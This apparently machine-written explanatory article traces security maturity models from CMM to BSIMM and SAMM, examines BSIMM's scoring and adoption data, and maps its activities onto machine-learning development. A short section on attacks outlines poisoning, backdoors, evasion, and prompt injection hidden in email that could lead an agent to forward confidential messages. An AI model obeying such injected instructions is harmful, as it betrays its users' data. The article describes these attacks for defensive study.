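# Maturity Models for Security Practice in Machine-Learning Development

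## Security maturity models and machine-learning systems

A maturity model describes how developed an organisation's practices are, usually in levels or scores. A security maturity model covers the work an organisation does to keep its software and data safe, such as training its programmers in security or testing its products for flaws before release. Companies use such models to assess their current practices, decide what to improve next and compare themselves with others. One of the best known is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), whose assessors have interviewed companies about their software security since 2008. Black Duck (2026), which publishes BSIMM, based the model's sixteenth edition on assessments of 111 organisations.

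BSIMM and similar maturity models were developed for conventional software. Many organisations now also build machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes partly from data. Such a system includes the data, model, code and infrastructure. Attackers can target it in ways that don't work on conventional software, so it is unclear how fully a list of security activities from 2008 covers it.

### From quality control to software security

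Maturity levels came to software from industrial quality control. In his 1979 book *Quality is Free*, Philip Crosby described five stages through which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the stages to software development. In 1986 Humphrey took the scheme to the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government had asked the institute for a way to assess its software contractors. The institute released a questionnaire in 1987 and the first full Capability Maturity Model in 1991.

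Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, defined the maturity of a software process as the extent to which it is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". They set out five levels:

1. Initial: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individuals.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and functionality well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
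3. Defined: the whole organisation has one documented process, which each project tailors to its needs.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and the quality of its products.
5. Optimizing: it uses those measurements to improve the process and prevent defects.

The levels form an ordinal scale, so level 4 ranks above level 2 but cannot be called twice as mature. Paulk and colleagues expected the move from the first level to the second to take several years, and each later move about two. They also acknowledged that companies at the lowest level often make products that work, though late and over budget. The levels describe how an organisation works, not the quality of any one product. Even in the early scheme, users too often mistook the questionnaire used to measure maturity for the model itself.

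Pöppelbuß and Röglinger (2011), in *What Makes a Useful Maturity Model?*, counted hundreds of maturity models, in fields from digital government to knowledge management. They described these models as theories, since each one assumes that organisations develop along a predictable path. They also reported that critics had called maturity models step-by-step recipes that oversimplify reality and rest on little evidence, and had pointed out that several different paths may be equally good. Academics and practitioners widely adopted the stage model of computing in organisations that Richard Nolan proposed in the 1970s, even though it produced conflicting results when researchers tested it.

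Software security took up the idea late. *Secure Software Lifecycle* (Williams, 2021) recounts that companies relied for years on "penetrate and patch", in which they attacked a finished product to find its weaknesses, or waited for someone else to, and then issued a fix. In 1998 the security researcher Gary McGraw argued for finding flaws earlier, through rigorous analysis of the software itself. Microsoft moved in the same direction after attackers repeatedly exploited its products and the advisory firm Gartner told companies to stop using its web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all staff a memo that made security the highest priority, and in 2006 the company published its internal procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle.

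Organisations with such programmes then needed a way to describe and compare them. Pravir Chandra created a model called OpenSAMM, from which two others descend, according to the OWASP SAMM project. The project maintains one of them, the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM), which anyone may use free of charge. The other is BSIMM, which McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess split off from an early version of SAMM because, Williams writes, they wanted to describe the state of practice.

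### Descriptive, prescriptive and comparative models

A descriptive model records the practices assessors find in organisations, without recommending any. BSIMM is the standard example in software security. Glas (2020), in *Comparing BSIMM & SAMM*, quotes an analogy from BSIMM's documentation in which a visitor to a neighbourhood counts the houses that have robot vacuum cleaners and reports the number, without telling anyone to buy one.

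A prescriptive model, such as SAMM, defines in advance what each level requires. A company that wants to improve its threat assessment, for example, can look up what it must do to reach the next level. Glas, who contributes to SAMM, notes that organisations choose their own targets and need not reach the top level in everything.

A comparative model sets one organisation's results beside those of others. If 70 of 100 assessed companies review their designs for security flaws and yours does not, the comparison reveals the omission but does not show whether the 70 are right. Comparison requires many past assessments. When Glas wrote, SAMM's maintainers were still working on a benchmark, but BSIMM held results from 130 organisations, so it is comparative as well as descriptive.

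These labels are used inconsistently in practice. Pöppelbuß and Röglinger treat them as purposes and allow one model to serve several. For them, a model is used descriptively whenever it assesses an organisation's present state against given criteria. Paulk and colleagues called the Capability Maturity Model descriptive, not prescriptive, because it does not tell an organisation how to improve. But its developers decided beforehand what each level demands, which makes it prescriptive in the sense given above. The inconsistency continues in *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (2026), which tests a model that rates how easily an organisation can replace its encryption methods. The paper calls that model prescriptive in one place and mainly descriptive in another. It also found that the criteria left a lot to the assessor's judgement. One criterion is whether "in-depth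 understanding" of the systems is available, and two careful people could easily disagree about that.

Maturity models also differ in what they rate. SAMM and BSIMM both rate an organisation's whole programme for making its software secure, which BSIMM calls a software security initiative. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates a single released version of an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and takes actions. A good rating for a company's programme does not guarantee that each product it releases is secure.

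### How developers make a machine-learning system

In *Characterizing machine learning process*, Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues (2018) adapted the Capability Maturity Model to machine learning at IBM. They argued that the framework needed reinterpreting because developers program ordinary software to meet a specification, whereas they train a machine-learning model on data, and it may never be right every time.

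To build a model that flags fraudulent card payments, for example, developers first collect a large number of past payments, each labeled honest or fraudulent. They clean the records, check the labels and make sure that the sample resembles the payments the model will process. Akkiraju and colleagues cite research in which preparing data took more than half the time in a model's life cycle.

The next step is to train the model, which is a mathematical function *f*(*x*, *w*). Here *x* is the description of a payment and *w* stands for the weights, the numbers that determine what the trained model does. A training algorithm repeatedly makes a prediction for each example, measures the error and adjusts *w* to reduce the average error. Nobody writes a rule for spotting fraud; what the model learns is stored in the weights, and a person who reads them will generally not find a line that explains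 a given decision.

The developers then evaluate the model on examples they kept out of training, since a model can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. At IBM, the person who led the training had no access to the test cases. If the results are good enough, engineers deploy the model by wrapping it in ordinary software and connecting it to the payment system. They then monitor it by logging its inputs and outputs and looking for errors and changes in the pattern of payments. They also feed new data into the next round of training.

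Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, go through the same steps with some differences. Their developers first train them on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjust them with smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, a step called fine-tuning. Most companies take a model that someone else has trained, perhaps fine-tune it, and connect it to their own documents and tools. They also inherit any fault that the supplier left in the model or that an attacker put there.

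### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by when they happen. During training, the main danger is poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters some of the training data. Crude poisoning makes the model worse overall. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. Researchers had already described poisoning attacks on a system for detecting computer worms in 2006 and on spam filters in 2008.

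Once a model is in use, attackers can manipulate its inputs. In an evasion attack, they change an input slightly so that the model misclassifies it. Researchers have made image-recognition models classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. Language models are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model will process. The attacker may type the instructions directly or hide them in a web page or email that the model later processes for someone else. Hidden instructions matter more as companies let models take actions. They can cause a chatbot that only summarises email to produce a false summary, but if the chatbot can also send email, it might forward confidential messages.

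In an extraction attack, someone with ordinary access to a deployed model queries it and can sometimes recover passages of its training data or determine whether a particular person's record was in it. Similar methods yield information about the model itself, such as its design or some of its weights.

An intruder who gets into the right server can copy a model's weights without having to query the model. Anyone with the complete weights can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. The intruder may get in through a stolen password or an unpatched machine, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such traditional attacks to ordinary cybersecurity. Much of protecting a machine-learning system is therefore work that security teams already know how to do. The rest is less certain, because the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can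 often give for their methods under stated conditions. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

Inside a company, "AI security" can mean protecting the machine-learning systems the company builds. It can also mean controlling how staff use AI products, most of which other companies supply. These controls cover which products staff may use, what data they may enter and what an agent may do in their name. "AI security" can also mean checking the code that AI writes for the company's programmers. Data scientists and engineers tend to look after the models, while the IT and compliance departments tend to set rules for staff and the software security team tends to review code.

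In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, 90 per cent of respondents believed that employees in their organisation used AI, though they may not know what their colleagues do. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* describes the controls on that use as uneven and in some cases untested.

SecureWorld's *AI Is Rewriting Software Faster than It Can Be Secured* reports a Black Duck study in which 95 per cent of organisations used AI tools to generate code, but only 24 per cent evaluated that code comprehensively. Black Duck sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in showing such a gap. "Comprehensively" here covers intellectual property, licences, security and quality together, so many of the other organisations may well test only for security. The underlying problem is still real. ITPro's *AI-generated code is fast becoming the biggest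 enterprise security risk* describes code that looks professional and ready to use but contains flaws that a hurried reviewer is likely to miss.

Some assessments now separate the life cycle of models from the use of AI in software development. UltraViolet Cyber's *Closing the Gap in Enterprise AI Security*, which introduces an interview study of ten organisations, lists them under separate headings. The preliminary draft of NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* divides the field differently, into securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attackers who use AI. BCG, a consultancy that surveyed 302 security chiefs in March 2026, makes a similar division. A company that reports progress on "AI security" could mean any of these.

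A hypothetical bank trains its own fraud model. Its data scientists know where every training record came from, and they check new labels before using them because criminals may report honest payments as fraud to make the model less accurate. They also test whether small changes to a fraudulent payment can keep the model from detecting it. Only four people can access the model's weights. Meanwhile, loan officers paste customers' tax returns into unapproved free chatbot accounts, and the mobile app team releases AI-written code after a quick glance.

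Suppose an assessor looks for ten activities under each of the three meanings and finds nine for the bank's own models, two for staff use of AI and three for AI-written code. The bank's total is 14 out of 30, or 47 per cent. A second bank with five, five and four gets the same total, although it protects its own models much less well and monitors its loan officers' use of AI more closely.

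## How BSIMM turns interviews into a model

### Nine firms and 110 activities

Work on BSIMM began in 2006 at Cigital, a software security consultancy that is now part of Black Duck, according to *What is the BSIMM?* by Synopsys, the software company that ran the model before Black Duck. In 2008 McGraw, Migues and Chess drew up a framework of categories from their own knowledge of the field. They then interviewed the executives in charge of software security at nine firms with a reputation for doing it well, identified 110 activities from the interviews and sorted them into the framework. According to Synopsys' *BSIMM Foundations Report* (2022), they also made a scorecard for each firm, asked the firms to check everything and corrected it where necessary. McGraw's web page *BSIMM* dates the published study to 2009 and names the ninth edition as the last he worked on directly.

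The framework has four domains, each with three practices. The thirteenth edition, from 2022, had 125 activities, and Black Duck counts 128 in the sixteenth. The table lists one activity from each domain and the number of firms in which assessors had observed it by 2022.

| Domain | Practices | Example of an activity | Firms (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Strategy & Metrics; Compliance & Policy; Training | SM1.4: Implement security checkpoints and associated governance | 117 |
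| Intelligence | Attack Models; Security Features & Design; Standards & Requirements | AM3.1: Have a research group that develops new attack methods | 9 |
| SSDL Touchpoints (checks during development) | Architecture Analysis; Code Review; Security Testing | CR1.4: Use automated code review tools | 107 |
| Deployment | Penetration Testing; Software Environment; Configuration Management & Vulnerability Management | SE1.2: Ensure host and network security basics are in place | 115 |

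Each label gives the practice, the level and a serial number, so SM1.4 belongs to Strategy & Metrics at level 1. An activity's full description can require less than its name suggests. For SM1.4, a firm needs points in its development process where someone gathers security results and gives an opinion on them, but nobody has to stop a release. A firm that holds software back until it passes, or until someone grants a recorded exception, also gets credit for SM2.2, "Enforce security checkpoints and track exceptions". Assessors observed SM2.2 in only 63 firms, so at least 54 firms had checkpoints but no credit for enforcing them.

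### How an assessment works

Every participating firm must already have a software security group, the internal team that runs its software security initiative. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) puts the work at about one consultant-month per firm, with roughly 20 in-person interviews. The assessors interview the head of the security group, some of its members, and a sample of people elsewhere in the firm who carry out security work or whose jobs the security rules affect. These wider interviews can reveal gaps that the head of the group doesn't know about, such as teams that don't scan their code.

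The assessors decide whether the firm carries out each activity. Synopsys lists three conditions for credit. The firm must do the activity widely enough across the organisation, formally enough that it happens the same way each time, and in enough depth to manage the risk. Suppose a firm reports that it uses automated code review tools. It would fail the first two conditions if only one of its forty teams ran a scanner, and did so irregularly. It would fail the third if all forty ran it on every change but nobody looked at the results.

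Synopsys also publishes instructions for firms that want to build their own scorecard. It tells them to collect data and artifacts that demonstrate an activity before giving themselves credit for it. An artifact might be a written policy, a list of people who completed a course, or a record of flaws found and fixed.

Assessors give each activity a 1 or a blank. A firm that barely qualifies gets the same 1 as a firm that does the activity superbly, and a firm that falls slightly short gets a blank. Firms that score themselves may use a finer scale, such as low, medium and high, but the published counts depend on yes-or-no decisions. Those decisions involve judgement, because "enough" coverage may look quite different in a firm with 100 developers than in one with 7,500. Large firms are also harder to assess because their business units may work in different ways. In 43 cases up to 2022, the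 assessors examined one or more business units as well as the central security group and combined the results into one view of the firm.

### Scorecards, charts and confidentiality

A firm's score is the number of activities the assessors observed there. An activity's observation rate is the share of all assessed firms in which they observed it. Scores in the 2022 data pool ranged from 12 to 100 out of a possible 125, and firms with initiatives up to 18 months old typically carried out about 33 activities.

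A scorecard marks each activity a firm carries out with a 1, leaves the rest blank, and shows beside them how many firms carry out each activity. Synopsys gives an example for an imaginary firm with a score of 41. The firm does the most common activity in nine of the twelve practices. It lacks the other three: security checkpoints, a scheme for classifying the data its software handles, and tests by outside penetration testers hired to attack its systems. Synopsys advises such a firm to consider whether it needs these activities, and adds that there is no inherent reason to adopt every activity in a practice.

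The BSIMM team long summarised scorecards with a spider chart, which has twelve spokes, one for each practice. In *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* (2018), McGraw, Migues and West plotted a firm's position on each spoke using a "high-water mark", the level, from 0 to 3, of the highest-level activity observed in that practice. By 2022 Synopsys was instead using the percentage of the practice's activities that the firm carried out. For a group of firms, both methods take the average on each spoke.

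High-water marks and percentages can rank the same firm's practices in opposite orders. Synopsys' imaginary firm carries out four of the 11 activities in Compliance & Policy, the highest at level 2, and four of the 13 in Configuration Management & Vulnerability Management, two of them at level 3. The second practice therefore has a higher high-water mark (3 against 2) but a lower percentage (31% against 36%). The percentage is the better summary because a single unusual activity can't push a practice to the edge of the chart, but it still counts every activity equally, regardless of how much each contributes to security.

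An average also doesn't show how much firms differ. By 2025, according to Black Duck's customer datasheet *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, firms were receiving a box plot, which can show the median and spread of results in each practice.

The BSIMM team keeps individual scorecards confidential and publishes only totals. It breaks the totals down by industry when an industry has enough firms to keep them anonymous; the smallest such group in 2022 was healthcare, with 11 firms. Many firms let the team publish their names, though not their results. The underlying data is harder to share as a result, because someone who knows which firms took part might identify a firm's record by its industry and number of developers. Weir and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements to use the data and could not release it, even with the names removed.

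### How activities enter, move and leave

BSIMM assigns each activity a level based mainly on how many firms carry it out, whereas the Capability Maturity Model prescribes what each level requires. Within each practice, the most frequently observed activities are at level 1, less common ones at level 2 and rare ones at level 3.

The cut-offs between levels vary by practice. In 2022, assessors had observed activity T1.8, which includes security material in the induction of new staff, in 53 of 130 firms. It was at level 1 because few firms did much in the Training practice. CMVM2.2, which tracks bugs found in running software until someone fixes them, was at level 2 even though assessors had observed it in 98 firms, nearly twice as many.

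The team looks for activities to move whose counts are out of line with others at the same level. McGraw and colleagues favoured moves that reduced the standard deviation within each level, a measure of how far the counts typically lie from their average. The team also considers the trend over several editions. In 2022 the team reviewed CP2.5, which keeps executives aware of their legal obligations on privacy, and left it at level 2 although 82 firms did it. A moved activity gets a new label, so readers comparing editions have to track it by name.

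Synopsys says level 3 activities are usually more difficult, and the old spider chart treated them as more mature. But an activity can be rare for reasons other than difficulty. "Use secure coding standards" began at level 1, moved to level 2 in the sixth edition and reached level 3 in the ninth, because fewer firms were doing it. Synopsys suggests that firms may drop such activities because they slow developers down, or because standard tools and libraries have made them less necessary. "Identify metrics and use them to drive resourcing" also went from level 1 to level 3, because other activities in the practice became much more common while its own rate stayed fairly steady.

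When assessors find something new, the team decides whether it is a new activity or a variation on an old one. A new activity enters at level 3 with zero observations. The team added one for cloud security in the ninth edition, and the number of firms credited with it rose from 0 to 9, 36, 59 and 79 over the next four editions. In 2022 it became the first activity to move from level 3 to level 1.

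Early counts for a new activity are misleadingly low. The twelfth edition introduced an activity for handling reports of flaws from outside researchers, and the thirteenth recorded it in 20 of 130 firms, or 15 per cent. But the assessors had measured only 44 firms in the intervening year, and most of the others had been assessed before the activity existed. If all 20 were among those 44, the rate among firms assessed for it was 45 per cent.

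The BSIMM team rarely removes activities. Between 2008 and 2022 it added 16 and removed one, bringing the total from 110 to 125. It kept "Enforce secure coding standards" even when no firm in the pool was doing it, and by 2022 three firms were doing it again.

The BSIMM team removes assessments from the data pool much more often than it removes activities from the model. It began discarding old assessments with the fifth edition and later tightened the rule, and by the ninth edition it excluded any assessment older than 42 months. A firm can stay in the pool by being assessed again. In 2022 the team added 27 firms and dropped 25, so about a fifth of the pool changed in one edition, although its size only rose from 128 to 130. By then, 254 firms had taken part in total.

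### An example with five firms

Suppose five firms make up the entire data pool and the model has one practice, code review, with four activities. The assessors record the following:

| Activity | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood | Elm | Observation rate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan all code automatically | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 |
| Have a colleague review every change | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 |
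| Write custom rules for the scanner | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | 2 of 5 (40%) | 2 |
| Search for malicious code planted by insiders | – | – | – | – | 1 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 |

The levels follow from the observation counts of 4, 4, 2 and 1. If the two activities with four observations share a level and the other two activities each have their own, all the counts within a level are equal. Any other way of dividing the activities in order among three levels would put unequal counts together.

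Elm's scorecard looks like this:

| Activity | Level | Other firms that do it | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan all code automatically | 1 | 4 of 4 | – |
| Have a colleague review every change | 1 | 3 of 4 | 1 |
| Write custom rules for the scanner | 2 | 2 of 4 | – |
| Search for malicious code planted by insiders | 3 | 0 of 4 | 1 |

Elm scores 2 out of 4, or 50 per cent. Its high-water mark is 3, the highest in the pool, although it is the only firm that does not scan its code. Alder scores 75 per cent with a high-water mark of 2. On a spider chart for the whole pool, the code review spoke would be at 55 per cent by the newer method and 1.8 out of 3 by the older one.

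A year later Alder's assessment is too old and leaves the pool. A new firm, Fir, joins, and its only activity is having colleagues review every change. The other four firms carry on as before. Scanning now has 3 observations out of 5, review still has 4, and custom rules and the search for malicious code have 1 each. The rate for scanning has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent and the rate for custom rules has halved, though no firm has stopped doing anything. If the team went by the counts alone, scanning would drop to level 2 and custom rules to level 3. Elm still does not scan its code, but the omission now looks less unusual on its scorecard.

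### Which activities firms adopt first

Observation rates show which activities are common at one moment, but not the order in which firms adopt them. Weir and colleagues studied that order using 322 assessments of 211 companies, made between 2008 and April 2020. The median company had 800 developers, 175 applications and a security group of six people. About four in five companies were based in America.

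The researchers limited their study to activities that development teams carry out themselves. Two of them independently sorted the 121 activities then in BSIMM, and at first they agreed surprisingly little. They discussed why, sorted the activities again and settled on 43. Of these, they classed 16 as prevention, which keeps flaws out of a product, 20 as detection, which finds the flaws that get in, and seven as response, which deals with flaws in software already in use.

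Twelve of the 43 activities each appeared in at least 65 per cent of assessments since 2015. The next most common, an inventory of applications in use, appeared in 47 per cent.

| Activity | Type | Share of assessments since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Put basic host and network security in place | Prevention | 89% |
| Hire external penetration testers | Detection | 86% |
| Review security features | Detection | 84% |
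| Test unusual and extreme inputs | Detection | 80% |
| Report bugs found in operation back to developers | Response | 78% |
| Send penetration test results to the bug-tracking system | Response | 73% |
| Track bugs found in operation until someone fixes them | Response | 73% |
| Use automated code review tools | Detection | 72% |
| Turn legal and regulatory constraints into software requirements | Prevention | 70% |
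| Be able to change code in an emergency | Response | 69% |
| Base tests on security requirements and features | Detection | 67% |
| Use penetration testing tools internally | Detection | 65% |

In 92 per cent of assessments the firm carried out at least six of the twelve.

A single assessment does not record when a firm began an activity, so Weir and colleagues studied the order of adoption using the 70 companies assessed more than once. For each pair of consecutive assessments, they calculated the share of activities in the later one that were new. Suppose a firm's second assessment finds ten detection activities, two of them new, and four prevention activities, two of them new. The shares are 20 per cent for detection and 50 per cent for prevention, which suggests that the firm generally took up prevention later.

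Across the 70 companies, the share of new activities averaged 29 percentage points higher for the other 31 activities than for the twelve common ones. It was 9 points higher for prevention than for detection, a small difference that varied greatly between firms. Detection and response did not differ significantly. The researchers chose these comparisons in advance and tested their programs on scrambled data, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance pattern.

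Weir and colleagues concluded that firms adopt the twelve activities most often, before the other activities, and together. The evidence that firms adopt them early is fairly good, though it partly reflects how common they are, because an activity that most firms already have at their first assessment can seldom be new at the second. The order in which firms adopt the twelve is unknown.

The evidence for "together" is weaker. To find activities that occur together, the researchers defined the distance between two activities as

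distance = 1 − (assessments with both) ÷ (assessments with at least one).

In the invented pool's first year, three firms both scan and review their code and all five do at least one of the two, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Common activities come out close on this measure even when they are unrelated. If two unrelated activities each occur in 80 per cent of firms, 64 per cent will have both by chance and 96 per cent at least one, which gives a distance of 0.33. For two unrelated activities at 20 per cent, the distance is 0.89. The twelve would therefore probably have formed a group even if they were unrelated. When the researchers looked instead for activities that firms had adopted between the same two assessments, they found only three small groups. One was made up of cloud computing activities, and the researchers could not explain the other two.

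Firms also drop activities. In repeat assessments, 20 per cent of firms had started requiring code review for all projects, and 13 per cent had stopped requiring it. The number of prevention and detection activities varied widely until 2015, although Weir and colleagues had expected steady growth from 2008 onwards. They suggest that the early participants were a very mixed group. From 2015 to 2020, prevention activities roughly doubled and detection activities rose by about 30 per cent.

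The researchers inferred that the twelve common activities are probably the most valuable and cost-effective. Their data cannot establish this because it records what firms do, not how many flaws or break-ins follow. Two of the four researchers worked for Synopsys, which sold the assessments, and outsiders cannot check the calculations because the data is confidential. The researchers limit their conclusions to medium-sized and large companies that have a security group and are willing to pay for an assessment.

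### Awareness training and the changing pool

Black Duck reported in a PR Newswire press release that all the organisations in the first BSIMM study gave their staff software security awareness training, and that the rate had steadily declined to 51.2 per cent in the fifteenth edition. The figures are correct, but they describe different sets of firms, so they do not show that nearly half of firms abandoned the training.

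| Edition | Firms in the pool | Firms with awareness training | Observation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSIMM1 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| BSIMM2 | 30 | about 24 | about 80% |
| BSIMM9 | 120 | 80 | 66.7% |
| BSIMM13 | 130 | 71 | 54.6% |
| BSIMM15 | 121 | 62 | 51.2% |

In Security Boulevard's *BSIMM15 highlights compliance and AI security* (2025), Black Duck's spokesman, Lyman, pointed out that the original nine firms were leaders in the field. He said the training rate began to fall as soon as other firms joined, and put it at about 80 per cent in the second edition. That first drop of 20 points could have happened without any firm ending its training. If the original nine all kept theirs, training at 15 of the 21 newcomers, or 71 per cent, would have produced the new figure.

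The later decline needs more explanation, because the number of firms with training also fell, from 80 in the ninth edition to 62 in the fifteenth, while the pool stayed about the same size. Yet training became more common among firms that stayed in BSIMM. Of the 54 firms in the 2022 pool with at least two assessments, 32 gave awareness training at the first and 36 at the second. Among the 19 with at least three, the number rose from 10 at the first to 14 at the third. These are net figures, so some firms may have stopped giving the training.

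The rest of the 2022 pool must therefore have had a lower rate. If the 54 returning firms had not changed since their second assessment, 35 of the 71 observations came from the other 76 firms, a rate of 46 per cent. The returning firms' rate at their first assessment was 59 per cent. So the fall seems to come largely from firms with training leaving the pool as their results aged and being replaced by firms less likely to have it. Firms that pay for repeat assessments may also be unusually committed to security, in which case their rise is weak evidence about other firms.

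Newer initiatives may really do less awareness training than older ones did at the same stage, and they may also train people differently. Between the ninth and fifteenth editions, the rate for on-demand individual training rose from 39 to 50 per cent, and the rate for security material in staff induction from 19 to 41 per cent. When Black Duck released the sixteenth edition, it listed the need for more agile training among the pressures on firms. Some firms may have replaced a general course with shorter lessons that developers take when they need them, but the changing pool affects these increases as much as it affects the decline.

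## Which security activities carry over to machine learning

Each BSIMM activity needs to be assessed separately, because some suit a machine-learning system as they stand while others miss the parts that make it different from conventional software. An activity applies unchanged if a firm's current practice would also cover the machine-learning system. It applies with a new object if the method still works but the firm must extend it to something conventional software lacks, such as weights or training data. A machine-learning system also needs a few activities that have no counterpart in conventional software.

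The distinction affects scoring. When an activity applies unchanged, an assessor can use the old description. When it applies to a new object, such as model weights, a firm can earn credit under the old description without protecting its model. For example, a firm that lets only authorised staff change its source code would pass even if it kept its weights on a shared drive. When the old scorecard has no counterpart for an activity, an assessor using it won't notice if the activity is missing.

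| Activity | Classification | What changes for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Host and network security basics | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Standard login and logging services | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Code review | Unchanged, for code only | Weights are out of its reach |
| Access control | New object | Must cover weights and training data |
| Code integrity | New object | Must cover model files and datasets |
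| Software bill of materials | New object | Must list models and datasets |
| Penetration testing | New object | Must test how the model behaves |
| Attack patterns | New object | Must include attacks on data and models |
| Fixing reported flaws | New object | May require retraining the model |
| Checks on training data | No counterpart | – |
| Training on adversarial examples | No counterpart | – |

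These classifications are judgements. Much of the support for them comes from *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which adapts NIST's general guidance to AI.

### Reasons for the classifications

The servers that train or run a model need the same patches and firewalls as any others. Booth and colleagues make no AI-specific additions to the general advice on securing developers' computers, or on using standard services for logins and logs instead of writing new ones.

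Code review also carries over, because machine-learning systems contain plenty of ordinary code. CIS and SAFECode (2026), two bodies that publish security guidance, recommend testing and reviewing AI-written code the same way as human-written code. But code review has a serious limit in machine learning, because reviewers can't read a model's weights as code.

Access control restricts who can open or change a file, whatever the file contains. Booth and colleagues recommend extending it to model weights, letting people use them only indirectly and perhaps barring all human access. Attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, so Booth and colleagues also advise firms to track which models were trained on sensitive data, such as health records, and to decide whether to limit the use of those models to people already cleared to see the data.

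Code integrity means making sure that the code a firm ships is the code it intended to ship, as Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026) explains. One method is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. Developers can hash a model's weights as well as its code. A matching hash shows that a customer has the same model the developer released, but the hash will still match if that model was trained on poisoned data.

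A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and how they relate to each other. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners issued a new baseline for these lists. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (2026) reports that the baseline applies to AI systems but has no AI-specific fields. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that an ordinary list omits the "model cards" and "data cards" that describe how developers built and trained a model. For these, CISA refers readers to guidance from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which keeps all the ordinary elements and adds others for AI.

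Penetration testers can attack a model's behaviour as well as the software around it, for instance by trying to get a chatbot to reveal another customer's details. A conventional firm might schedule a new test after a major code change, but a model can behave differently after retraining even if the code hasn't changed. Booth and colleagues recommend testing again whenever developers retrain a model or add a source of data.

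Developers usually fix a flaw in conventional software by editing the faulty lines. But Amershi, Begel and colleagues point out in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019) that an engineer can't correct a model's parameters in a text editor and may have to retrain or replace the model. That can take as much work as building the original. Booth and colleagues advise firms to decide beforehand when they would return to an earlier version, and to be ready to carry on without the model.

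Checks on training data resemble input validation, in which a program rejects malformed or dangerous data, but a poisoned record can be well formed. A stolen-card payment labelled "honest" has a valid date, amount and account number. It is harmless to the program that reads it and causes harm only when the model learns from it. Checks on training data therefore have to establish whether a record is true and how it will affect the model, which input validation doesn't cover.

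Training on adversarial examples adds manipulated inputs, labeled with the right answers, so that the model learns to resist them. Conventional testers also try strange inputs, but only to find faults for programmers to fix, whereas adversarial examples change the model itself. Booth and colleagues recommend controls on their use, since badly chosen examples could make the model worse.

### The nine stages of development

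Amershi and colleagues studied how teams at Microsoft build machine-learning systems, using interviews with 14 engineers and a survey with 551 responses. They divided the work into nine stages. The right-hand column below shows where the eleven activities mainly belong. The column is not from their study, which did not cover security.

| Stage | What the team does | Security activities |
|---|---|---|
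| Model requirements | Decides what machine learning should do and which type of model suits it | Attack patterns |
| Data collection | Gathers data or finds existing datasets | Checks on training data; access control; bill of materials |
| Data cleaning | Removes inaccurate records | Checks on training data |
| Data labelling | Gives each record the correct answer | Checks on training data |
| Feature engineering | Selects the information the model will use | Code review |
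| Model training | Fits the model to the data | Training on adversarial examples; access control; code review |
| Model evaluation | Tests the model on data kept aside | Penetration testing |
| Deployment | Installs the model where people will use it | Code integrity; bill of materials; host and network basics; standard login and logging services |
| Monitoring | Looks for errors in use | Fixing reported flaws |

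Three of the nine stages involve collecting, cleaning and labelling data, which a scorecard for conventional software barely covers. Engineers at every level of experience ranked finding and managing data as their main challenge. Amershi and colleagues found that version-control tools worked much better for code than for data, although the data could change several times a day. Some Microsoft teams tagged each model with the data used to train it, and each dataset with its origin and the version of the code that extracted it. With such tags, a firm that discovers a poisoned dataset can find every model trained on it.

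After evaluation or monitoring, a team may have to return to any earlier stage. A bank, for instance, needs fresh examples of fraud when criminals adopt new methods. Each round produces new weights, so the team has to repeat the data checks, tests and signatures. An assessor who sees good records for a model trained in March therefore learns little about the model that replaced it in June.

Amershi and colleagues also tried to measure maturity stage by stage. They asked engineers to score the two stages they spent most time on against six statements, such as whether the team had documented or automated the work, and averaged the scores. They intended the measure to be descriptive and did not define levels. The averages correlated with the engineers' ratings of how effective the team was, with coefficients between 0.50 and 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. This is weak support for the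 measure, because the same people gave both ratings in the same survey, and someone proud of the team might have scored it highly on everything. None of the six statements concerned security.

### Finding risks component by component

Starting from a list of existing activities makes it easy to overlook ones that nobody has needed before. Gary McGraw, one of BSIMM's creators, and his colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a think tank, later started instead with the parts of a machine-learning system and asked what could go wrong with each. This is an architectural risk analysis, which looks for weaknesses in a system's design rather than errors in individual lines of code.

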